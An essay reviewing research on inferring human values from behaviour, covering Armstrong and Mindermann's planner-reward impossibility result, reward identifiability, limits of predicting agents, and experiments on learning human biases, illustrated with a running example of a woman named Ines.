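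Steinhardt and Evans show that assumptions about how people make decisions can greatly change the values inferred from their behaviour. In their simulation, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. They ran inverse reinforcement learning on her choices with a model that assumes noisy rationality. After six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Given the same data, a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

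Accuracy can even favour the wrong values. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors in its details would bring it below 99%. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the better model would also predict finer details, such as which tasks the person does and in what order, but they point out that crude models of word sequences long predicted text better than models built on grammar. Large language models have since learned a good deal of grammar without anyone building it in, so very capable predictors may be less prone to this failure. They would still face Christiano's problem, in which the predictions are already perfect.

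### Planner and reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward pair is *compatible* with the observed policy *π* if

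$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume that the observer already knows *π* completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so observing more behaviour would add nothing.

Suppose Ines faces only three situations, and her choice in one has no effect on the others. She declines a job in another city, visits her brother on a free Friday, and keeps sleeping when her alarm rings. All the pairs below produce these choices. Each cell gives the reward for what she does, then the reward for the alternative.

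| Pair | Planner | Declines job / accepts | Visits brother / stays home | Sleeps on / runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Takes the best action, but the easiest one just after waking | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Rational | Always takes the best action | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.5 |
| Anti-rational | Always takes the worst action | −0.6 / −0.2 | −0.8 / −0.1 | −0.7 / −0.5 |
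| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and always declines, visits and sleeps on | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The "reasonable" pair is roughly how her friends would describe her. An AI that adopted its reward function would help her get up and run. An AI with the rational pair's reward would let her sleep, and one with the anti-rational pair's reward would push her into the distant job and keep her away from her brother. The indifferent pair's reward would give an AI no reason to do anything. The greedy pair's reward is a record of her policy, with 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, so an AI that adopted it would try to keep her behaving exactly as she does now.

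Many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for *every* reward function and every policy *π*, some planner maps the reward function to *π*. One such planner ignores its input and always returns *π*. In the example, if a reward function specifies only which action is better in each situation, there are 8 reward functions and 8 policies, and so 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, planners. Whichever of the 8 reward functions Ines has, exactly 2,097,152 planners map it to her actual behaviour. If all planners are equally likely to begin with, her behaviour is therefore no evidence about her reward function.

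This is a *no-free-lunch* theorem, meaning that no method of inference beats any other until someone makes assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann add a bound on the damage, which they take from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. The *regret* of a policy *ρ* under a reward function *R* is the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy for *R*. If the AI knows nothing about *R*, then whatever policy *ρ* it follows,

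$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\rho, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\rho',\, R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\rho', R)$$

So whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some possible reward function. Suppose it makes a single choice for Ines between two options. Its regret is greatest, at 2, when it picks an option worth −1 over one worth 1. It can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, and no other rule guarantees less.

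### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

A no-free-lunch theorem is rarely alarming on its own. One also applies to predicting the future from the past, and scientists get round it by preferring simple hypotheses, a rule known as Occam's razor. The natural approach here is to do the same and choose the simplest pair that fits. A planner that ignores its input seems contrived, so one might expect any sensible measure of simplicity to penalise it.

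Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. Take any compatible pair (*p*, *R*). A short instruction, "apply *p* to *R*", turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy *π*. Another short instruction turns a program for *π* into a program for the indifferent pair, since that pair is only *π* with a label saying "planner" and a reward of zero. Putting these together gives

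$$K(p_{\pi}, 0) \;\leq\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\leq\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where *p_π* is the planner that always returns *π*, and *c₁* and *c₂* are the lengths of the two instructions. The inequality holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest. The indifferent pair is therefore within a small constant of the simplest possible one, and similar steps show the same for the greedy pair and its negative. These are the *degenerate* pairs.

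Another result concerns pairs with the opposite goal. Define −*p* as the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so (−*p*, −*R*) always produces the same behaviour as (*p*, *R*), and

$$\left|\,K(-p, -R) - K(p, R)\,\right| \;\leq\; c$$

for a similarly small *c*. Simplicity can hardly distinguish a woman who wants to see her brother from one who wants to avoid him and is consistently terrible at it.

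The constants depend on the programming language but not on the person. If describing Ines's policy took a billion bits, the degenerate pairs might add a few hundred. Someone could get around the theorem by inventing a language in which the reasonable pair has a one-symbol name, so the theorem covers only "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions are short. This restriction seems fair because the conversions need little more than a minus sign and a loop that compares actions.

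Readers often suggest a measure of complexity that also counts running time, but the indifferent pair runs as fast as Ines's policy itself. The greedy pair looks slow, because its planner has to compute the policy once for every action it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it can be made nearly as fast if the planner may inspect the program that computes the reward and take a shortcut. In practice, nobody trains networks by searching for the shortest program. In his introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah noted that the proof does not clearly carry over to the methods that machine learning uses to keep models simple. He still thought it suggested that those methods would fail too.

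### The step without a proof

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair, but not that the reasonable pair is more complex. If the reasonable pair were the simplest, a preference for simplicity would slightly favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the reasonable pair to be much more complex than the simplest one, which they conjecture and argue for informally.

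Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of information, including how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, people offered different prices for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include such facts and specify which part of the behaviour is the error. Judgements about error also vary. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answer is rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many choices break the rules of expected utility, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with many "reasonable" pairs, and picking one takes information that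 the policy does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

A critic replied that none of this addresses the real question. The reasonable pair is certainly complicated, but so is Ines's policy, and the shortest way to write down the policy may be to write down what she wants and how she goes wrong. The indifferent pair contains the whole policy, so it would then contain the reasonable pair too, plus some extra description. He also thought the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and there too a degenerate explanation is possible, in which the initial conditions are the entire history of the universe and the laws do nothing.

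Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy, and that unlimited data and computing power would let them finish. Someone looking for Ines's values would still have to choose between the pairs. He also compared the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into only the first. The reasonable pair unpacks into Ines's policy and a complicated map of her biases, while the indifferent pair unpacks into the policy and an empty map. The critic objected that this assumes the two pictures are unrelated, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to compute the biases from the policy, but said that nobody has found one.

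The exchange did not settle the conjecture. The critic is right that the paper's arguments mainly show that the reasonable pair is complex, and show less about how it compares with the shortest description of the policy. But defending Occam's razor his way requires people to have something like a reward in their heads that drives what they do. Another participant said he would be astonished if they did. The critic himself expected that better theories of the brain would describe many components, and that people would then argue about which components an AI should be faithful to.

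The result about negated rewards is proved without the conjecture, but it is also the easiest to overcome. One reader pointed out that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which is reason enough to discard both the negated and the indifferent pair. Armstrong agreed that a couple of bits of information exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but he worries about the many others, such as one that treats Ines as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends. He and Mindermann call the extra information needed *normative assumptions*. They think people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

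### What a rational person's behaviour leaves open

Even if an observer knew Ines's planner exactly, her reward function would still be uncertain. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) later established how much uncertainty would remain. They take various kinds of data, assume an infinite supply of each, and work out which changes to the reward function would leave the data exactly the same.

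If Ines chooses according to the noisy formula, two kinds of change are invisible. One is *potential shaping*, which assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each state and replaces the reward for going from *s* to *s′* by

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *β* is the discount factor. For example, someone could add a bonus for arriving in a town and take it away again, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves. The additions cancel over any journey, so she makes the same choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the matching theorem for simpler reward functions that depend only on the state and the action. There, behaviour determines the reward up to such a potential.

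Economists usually get a single answer by fixing the reward of one reference action in every state. They might give an outside option an immediate reward of zero, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes. For Ines, this could mean that an evening at home is worth zero whether she is ill, lonely or content. This assumption may be convenient, but her behaviour could never confirm it.

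The other invisible change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose Ines can take a direct train, worth 0.2 to her, or a connection that arrives on time half the time. One reward function gives the connection 1 for arriving on time and −1 for arriving late, and another swaps these values. The connection averages zero under both, so both predict the same probability that she will take the direct train, which she usually does. An AI then improves the railway so that the connection is on time 90% of the time. The connection is now worth 0.8 under the first reward function and −0.8 under the second, so an AI that had learned the second would steer her away from the better service.

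Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the consequences of actions change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can assign any average reward to the actions affected. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on outcomes as well as actions, which is how most people would describe caring whether a train is late. If the consequences stay the same, most of the ambiguity is harmless, because the reward functions that fit the behaviour all have the same best policy. But Marks's plan is for an agent with considerable power to act on the world, so its situation will change.

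Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity, and a good predictor could supply that data. A company could ask it how Ines would choose under a thousand imaginary timetables, and under most of them her predicted choices would rule out the reward function that favours late trains. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that adding environments does not reduce the kind of ambiguity they describe, because the policy they start from already covers every environment.

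Comparisons look even more promising. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare short stretches of behaviour and their errors follow the noisy formula exactly, the data fully determine the reward for every transition that can happen. The errors help because an observer can infer how much better one option is from how rarely the person picks the other, whereas comparisons without errors give only the order of the options. This result therefore depends on an exact assumption about how people make errors, which is what Christiano said was missing.

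Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of human choice will ever be free of error outside very narrow domains, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which being wrong about the options open to a person was sometimes catastrophic. The first finding suggests that even a rough account of Ines's mistakes could help in extracting her values. The second suggests that a company could get her values badly wrong if it sees her purchases and messages but not what she thought she could afford.

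### Behaviour in a changed world

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's complete policy. A real predictor learns from records of a limited range of situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer from such records about other situations. The paper is about AI agents, but its assumptions are general. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to a causal model of the world, that the observer can see the utility but not the model, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

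Bellot and colleagues use the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. The AI can predict exactly how each one affects a disease and the patient's blood pressure. The company then considers using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that match all the earlier data. In one, treatment B succeeds for 80% of these patients and A for 20%. In the other, B succeeds for 40% and A for 80%. An outside observer can't tell which model the AI uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. From the data, they can conclude only that the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A must lie between −0.4 and 0.8.

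They prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one action in a case like this. If the agent learns that something has changed, and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can never rule out any action. Data from several environments and knowledge of the causal structure each narrow the range.

All of this assumes that the observer can see the agent's utility. If the observer can't see it, the records place no limits on what the agent would prefer in the new environment, unless one assumes a link between what the observer measures and what the agent wants. In the medical example, suppose that when the measured outcome is good, the AI also regards it as good at least 90% of the time. The lower limit on B's advantage is then −0.64, compared with −1, the lowest possible value, without that assumption.

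The plan aims to find Ines's utility, which is hidden, so the theorem counts against extraction in two ways. Her recorded behaviour does not determine what she would prefer once an AI has changed the world around her. It also does not guarantee that a predictor trained on it would forecast her behaviour there correctly, since two predictors could match every record and still disagree. The thousand imaginary timetables are therefore only as reliable as the predictor's guesses about them. Those guesses may be good in practice, because networks are trained on many people in a great variety of circumstances, but Ines's records alone cannot establish that they are.

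### Opening the model

These limits apply to an observer who sees only behaviour. Marks's plan seems to avoid them by reading the predictor's internal state, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside does help. A poker player holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent has two particular cards. He bets confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his manner that he has the cards. These opposite goals lead to the same call. But if she ran on a program, anyone who inspected it could check whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are high, or estimates them from his behaviour and calls when they are low.

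This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and the variables in a brain or a trained network have no names.

Armstrong later divided access to an agent into three levels. With *black-box* access, an observer can find out what the agent does in any situation. With *white-box* access, the observer can also follow the algorithm step by step. With *structured white-box* access, the observer also knows what the parts are, such as which module holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions. Complete access at one level does not give access at the next, because many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and people can label the parts of a single algorithm in many ways.

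A preference for simplicity works well for getting from a black box to a white box, and Armstrong thinks it can often pick out a good algorithm. It fails when the labels have to be added. Suppose a diagram shows two modules that both receive observations and feed into an action selector. Someone could label one "beliefs" and the other "preferences", then swap the labels without changing the diagram. They could also shrink both modules until they only pass information along, and count the rest of the agent as the action selector, which gives the indifferent pair again. Expanding the "preferences" module to include nearly everything gives the greedy pair. These labellings are simpler than a sensible one because they don't require specifying where one module ends and the next begins.

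A company that had built Marks's predictor would have white-box access to the predictor but only black-box access to Ines. The predictor reproduces her behaviour, but its algorithm may be quite different from her brain's. It might, for example, compare her with thousands of similar people. A reporter that labelled the predictor's parts perfectly would describe one workable model of her, and the company would need a further reason to believe that the "preferences" in that model were hers.

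In another of Armstrong's examples, an agent presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the agent switches to a different button, and it switches back if the outsider presses X again. That is the complete algorithm, and without labels it fits several interpretations. The agent may want to press the first button, with X acting like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, with X freeing it from an annoying obligation. Or X may change what it enjoys. For Ines, X could be an advertisement. A perfect predictor would forecast that she buys the coat after seeing it, but whether the advertisement informed her, manipulated her or changed her taste depends on how the algorithm is labelled.

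Some readers thought Armstrong was too pessimistic about simplicity. One asked him to imagine describing a hockey match in which the teams change ends at the start of the second period, so that every player begins to skate, pass and shoot in the opposite direction. If the description separates what the teams want from how they play, only what they want has to be changed. If people find it useful to treat agents as having preferences, an AI that predicts agents probably will too.

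Armstrong replied that the best way to divide an agent into parts to describe it briefly is unlikely to be the best way to separate its preferences from everything else. People find the division easy because they have a theory of mind, a built-in way of explaining others by their beliefs and desires, and a system without one might divide things differently. He made a related point in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat things as having beliefs and goals in order to predict them. A description that is useful for prediction may not be useful to someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences. But Armstrong agreed that the question deserved empirical work.

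The hockey example gives good reason to expect that a predictor will contain *something* like goals, such as a variable for Ines's wish to be near her brother. But a variable for how weak her resolve is just after waking could be just as useful and compact. Pressure to predict well may produce both variables without marking which one an AI should serve and which one it should help her overcome. In hockey, the rules define winning, so nobody has to infer it from the play.

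Another objection was that preferences may be a function that only onlookers compute from many quantities inside the agent, as a doctor computes a patient's body mass index, rather than a part of the agent. In that case, a search for a value component would fail even if the predictor were a perfect copy of Ines. Armstrong largely accepted this, saying that preferences are a way in which people interpret an agent and that the function would be a labelled model in the onlookers' heads. He thought the function might still turn out to be a natural abstraction once people had put some effort into defining preferences.

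If Armstrong is right, a reporter could still be useful, because it could compute the function from the predictor's internal quantities even if the predictor never does. Its trainers would have to specify which function to compute. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few assumptions about what preferences are like would let an algorithm quickly sort the human brain into plausible modules. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even many labelled examples would not separate them.

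## Assumptions that would separate values from the rest of the model

If neither Ines's behaviour nor a complete view of her algorithm shows which part of her is her values, someone has to supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People can state these as rules, give them as labelled examples, build them into the design of a learning system, or include them in a formula that scores candidate utility functions.

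### Rules about what a preference is

Armstrong later widened the idea to cover every label on the parts of an agent, and called the broader claims *structural assumptions*. Some are almost trivial, such as that beliefs and preferences both change with new information and both affect which action the agent selects. This assumption rules out absurd labels, but it still allows the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" to be swapped.

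A stronger rule is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. Armstrong suggests measuring how much information flows from the agent's observations into each module. When Ines hears that her train is late, one module changes at once and the other hardly changes, so the steadier one is labelled "preferences". The rule also excludes the greedy labelling, because a "preferences" module that contains nearly all of Ines would change with everything she sees. It does not exclude the indifferent pair, because a reward of zero never changes. Only a further requirement that preferences affect her actions would exclude that pair.

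The rule also gives wrong results in ordinary cases. Ines's wish for lunch comes and goes within hours, while her belief that her brother is fond of her has lasted for decades. Armstrong discusses a case similar to the lunch example, in which an observer can describe either a desire for food that appears with hunger or a constant desire to eat when hungry. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, but only the constant desire looks like a preference under the rule.

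More specific assumptions rule out more labellings. Armstrong's examples include the claims that sudden changes in preferences come with personal crises, that a red face and shouting mean anger, and that some particular behaviour shows a bias. *Humans interpreting humans* suggests that there are many such claims, because people model each other and themselves in very similar ways. For example, nearly everyone agrees that drunk people are worse at carrying out their long-term plans.

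*Anchoring vs Taste* helps explain why people need to supply such obvious facts. It describes a simplified human who watches a film scene about the price of a chocolate bar and then decides what to pay for one. She offers more if the price in the film was high, and her offer also depends on whether the bar contains nuts. People would call the effect of the film a bias, known as anchoring, and the effect of the nuts a taste. The post then constructs a second agent that behaves in exactly the same way, but whose values include the film price and whose response to nuts is an error. Nobody would think a human had this combination of values and errors, but observing behaviour alone can't rule it out.

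These assumptions reflect people's disagreements as well as their common sense. *Three anchorings* lists three situations in which one detail changes what people pay for chocolate. One effect is clearly a bias, another is clearly a preference, and the third is debatable. An AI could learn the clear cases from almost anyone, but it would have to take a side on the debatable one.

### How many assumptions it would take

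*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples. They might say that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often fail to consider options they have never seen. A learning algorithm generalises from these labels to its own categories of preference, belief and bias, which turn out to be close to the human ones.

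Separating Ines's values from her mistakes may take a lot of information, and a few labels contain little. Armstrong hopes the labels would make other sources usable. Psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels contain much information about what people want and where they go wrong, but an algorithm can use it only if it reads the texts roughly as people do. The simplest explanation of the texts is still that their writers are perfectly rational and that their writing is just more behaviour, like a dishonest politician's speech. If the labels give the algorithm a basic idea of what a preference is, it could begin to treat the texts as testimony, allowing for lies, metaphors and exaggeration.

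In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so mixed together that a few examples cannot separate them. Some biases may resemble preferences more than other biases. Anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a taste, as the chocolate buyer shows, but has little in common with hindsight bias. Armstrong points out that brains often reuse the same parts, so moral judgements about purity draw on the emotion of disgust. In this scenario, the algorithm's categories would be right for the labelled examples but wrong for others. Correcting a mistake would help only in similar cases, and a more intelligent algorithm would do no better, because the difficulty lies in the categories.

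More text wouldn't necessarily help either. Armstrong gives the example of a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To learn anything about preferences from it, a reader has to judge whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how far he was exaggerating. Those judgements already require a working idea of what people believe and want.

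A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested using people's *approval* as a separate source of evidence. Ines sleeps through her alarm, but she might approve of her brother ringing to wake her. If her preferences are the same whether she is acting or judging, differences between what she does and what she approves of must come from her biases. He gave the example of discounting, where people favour the present more in their actions than in what they say they want. He accepted that some labels would still be necessary, though perhaps far fewer, and thought that experiments would have to show how many.

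This suggestion is attractive because a predictor of Ines's messages has already been trained on evidence of both kinds. But it makes the normative assumption that her preferences stay fixed between the two. She might approve of running because it sounds admirable, but really prefer to sleep. Her approval would then also be biased, and someone would have to decide which of the two to correct.

Labelling biases may also be dangerous, because someone could use a list of Ines's weaknesses to manipulate her. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) gives his and Rebecca Gorman's argument that it is better for an AI to learn human preferences, labelled as preferences, than human biases, labelled as biases, however powerful or well aligned the AI is. But a company that wants to correct Ines's mistakes needs some model of them.

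### Why a general penalty on complexity is not enough

Designers of neural networks routinely deal with a similar excess of freedom. A large network has far more adjustable numbers than its task requires, so many settings fit the training data, yet training usually finds one that also works on new data. Designers encourage this through *regularisation*, which means adding a criterion besides accuracy to training, such as a penalty on large weights. Perhaps the right penalty could also push a predictor towards describing Ines in terms of beliefs and desires.

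One contributor to the debate used to think that an accurate model of the right kind would learn human values automatically, but he now doubts that any such kind exists. A model that treats people as perfectly rational assigns them clearly defined values, but to fit their behaviour it has to treat lottery tickets and driving without a seat belt as valuable in themselves. A model that allows for laziness and poor foresight is more realistic, but it permits many more explanations of the same actions. He thinks any model flexible enough to represent human values is also flexible enough to predict people without describing them as people do.

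Ordinary penalties don't address this choice. They limit the size of a network's weights or how much it relies on any one unit, and a predictor could satisfy them while comparing Ines with thousands of similar customers. A penalty aimed at the human way of reading minds would have to include a description of it, which would be far too complicated to write down. A second network could learn it from examples, but the designers would then need some reason to think it had learned the right thing.

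This argument is not a proof, and no experiment has tested it. Networks trained on text give some reason to doubt how widely it applies. People often write about each other's behaviour in terms of wants and beliefs, so a network that predicts text has to reproduce such explanations. That favours Armstrong's optimistic scenario, though a network could reproduce what people would say about Ines without representing what is true of her.

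### Predicting some values from others

People have many preferences that they have never had a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of preferring not to have a scorpion in one's bedroom. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, shares this preference. He infers this from other things that almost everyone values, such as health, since he can't have learned it from the cousin's behaviour towards scorpions.

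His explanation is that values have a *generative structure*, in which people value many things because they expect them to lead to others. He writes the value *V* of an outcome *o* as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where *r(o)* is what the outcome is worth in itself, and the sum covers its effects on other outcomes *xᵢ*. The impact on one outcome *x* is

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x\mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x\mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid \neg o)\big]$$

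where *P* stands for the person's own beliefs about what would happen if *o* came about, or did not.

Suppose Ines wants a flat by the station only because it would help her see her brother every week. Seeing him weekly is worth 1 to her, and not seeing him weekly is worth 0. She thinks the chance of weekly visits is 0.9 if she gets the flat and 0.5 if she doesn't, so the flat is worth 0.4 to her. If the railway closes and both chances fall to 0.2, the flat is worth nothing to her. An AI that had learned only that Ines values this flat would keep trying to get it for her. De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning can lead to this mistake, because a single reward function shows how much someone values an outcome but not why.

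De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are less complex than AI safety researchers usually assume, and that an AI could predict people's attitudes even to unprecedented catastrophes. The scorpion example makes this convincing for outcomes that threaten things people already care about, but less so for what people value for its own sake. His own list of what people value includes burgers, freedom of speech, the preservation of the tiger and a Liverpool goal, and no formula would predict all of these from a short list of basic values. The structure extends a set of known values, but somebody still has to find the basic values it starts from.

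The formula doesn't remove the ambiguity between beliefs and desires either. The flat would also be worth 0.4 if weekly visits were worth 4 to Ines and she thought the flat would raise their chance by only 0.1. Further observations could distinguish these cases, but reversing the sign of every *r* reverses every *V*, so the formula doesn't help rule out the pair with negated rewards. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs. If someone wants to smoke only because he wrongly thinks it harmless, the AI can compute the value of smoking with his beliefs or with accurate ones, and which it should use is a normative question.

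### Learning the planner from data

A designer might let a network learn someone's biases instead of writing them down. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate a standard algorithm for finding the best policy. It takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, so it can serve as the planner in a planner and reward pair. The researchers could adjust only the reward, only the planner, or both together until the pair reproduced the observed behaviour.

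Their simulated people, or demonstrators, moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly and five had a bias:

- a naive discounter set out for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way;
- a sophisticated discounter foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it;
- a myopic planner considered only rewards close by;
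- an overconfident planner underestimated the chance of slipping onto a bad square;
- an underconfident planner made long detours around bad squares.

Each of the six also had a noisy version, which made the total twelve.

Because unrestricted learning would run into the impossibility theorem, Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They always assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, though Shah said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that he could not define this formally. In the code, they used one network for every map and relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. In one method, they also assumed that they knew the reward function for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. They learned the planner from those tasks, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In another method, they knew no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal.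 They first trained the planner to imitate a perfect agent, then adjusted the planner and reward together to fit the demonstrator.

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by having a perfect planner optimise it and measuring what percentage of the maximum possible true reward the planner collected. The table gives average percentages, calculated from their published results for each demonstrator.

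| Planner used to infer the reward | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network that started near-perfect, then learned with the reward | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network that learned with the reward from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
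| Exact planning algorithm, with no learning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

With the extra assumption, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. Without it, the inferred rewards were almost worthless. Shah explained that 2.6% is hardly better than the result of pursuing a random reward function, which would earn about zero because the true rewards were roughly symmetric around zero.

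Shah and colleagues moved the walls and tested how well each trained pair predicted the perfect planner's actions. The pair with a random start, whose reward function was useless, was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the pair that started near-perfect. It was also the most accurate for the other five demonstrators without noise, so a company choosing between these models by accuracy would have picked it. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that a model could predict well with a useless reward function, and this result showed it happening in a network trained by ordinary methods.

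Shah and colleagues were still disappointed with the learned planners, which recovered between 86 and 89% of the reward from a perfect demonstrator, while the exact algorithm recovered 98.1%. They judged that a network's imprecision as a planner lost more reward than learning the biases gained, and recommended a middle course that combines data with known facts about human error. The results in their table seem more mixed. The exact algorithm did best on demonstrators without noise, but it recovered only 8.7% of the reward when an otherwise perfect demonstrator was noisy, and people are noisy. Better networks may reduce the imprecision, but they wouldn't remove the need for an extra assumption.

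Those assumptions may fail for real people. Ines might plan her journeys well but her mornings badly. A planner learned from her journeys would then lead to wrong conclusions about her mornings. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Starting from a near-optimal planner suits tasks that people do well, which are the tasks where an AI has the least to correct.

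Known rewards are also hard to find, since a company seldom knows exactly what Ines wants. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah, mentioned a partial solution from economics, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility. This would give researchers a reliable reward function if people valued a chance of winning in proportion to its probability, but they do not.

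### Networks with a utility function built in

Psychologists have studied how people treat probabilities mainly by offering them gambles. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews attempts to predict people's choices with machine learning. In a 2015 competition, entrants received people's choices on 90 pairs of gambles and had to predict their choices on other pairs. Models designed by psychologists and economists tended to win. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) then introduced a dataset of more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems.

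Peterson and colleagues (2021) used data on about 10,000 pairs to compare theories of choice. They turned each theory into a restriction on a neural network. Under expected utility theory, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)\Big)$$

where *pᵢ* is the chance of winning *xᵢ*. A network can learn any smooth utility function *u*, but it has to combine the utilities in this way. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to account for departures from expected utility, replaces *pᵢ* with *w(pᵢ)*. The weighting function *w* describes how large a probability seems to the person, and a network can learn this too. In both models *u* is a designated value component, and nobody has to search for it.

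The required form helps separate *u* from *w*. Suppose Ines values money in proportion to its amount and takes probabilities at face value, while Tomas's utility is the square of the amount and he also squares probabilities. Both regard a half chance of €100, and otherwise nothing, as equal to €50 for certain. They always agree about which of two single-prize gambles is better. But a gamble that pays €100 or €60 with equal chances is worth €80 to Ines, while Tomas values it at 0.25 × (10,000 + 3,600) = 3,400, the same as about €58 for certain. If the alternative is €70 for certain, Ines gambles and Tomas does not, so their choices reveal the difference.

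The form of the model doesn't settle whether Tomas is making a mistake. An AI might treat *w* as a bias, keep his *u* and use the true probabilities. It would then value the gamble at 6,800, the same as a guaranteed €82, and advise him to refuse an offer of €75 that he would gladly accept. That may be good advice if he misjudges chances. But if he dislikes risk for its own sake, the AI has ignored part of what he wants. Prospect theory separates *u* from *w*, but treating one as his values and the other as error requires a normative assumption.

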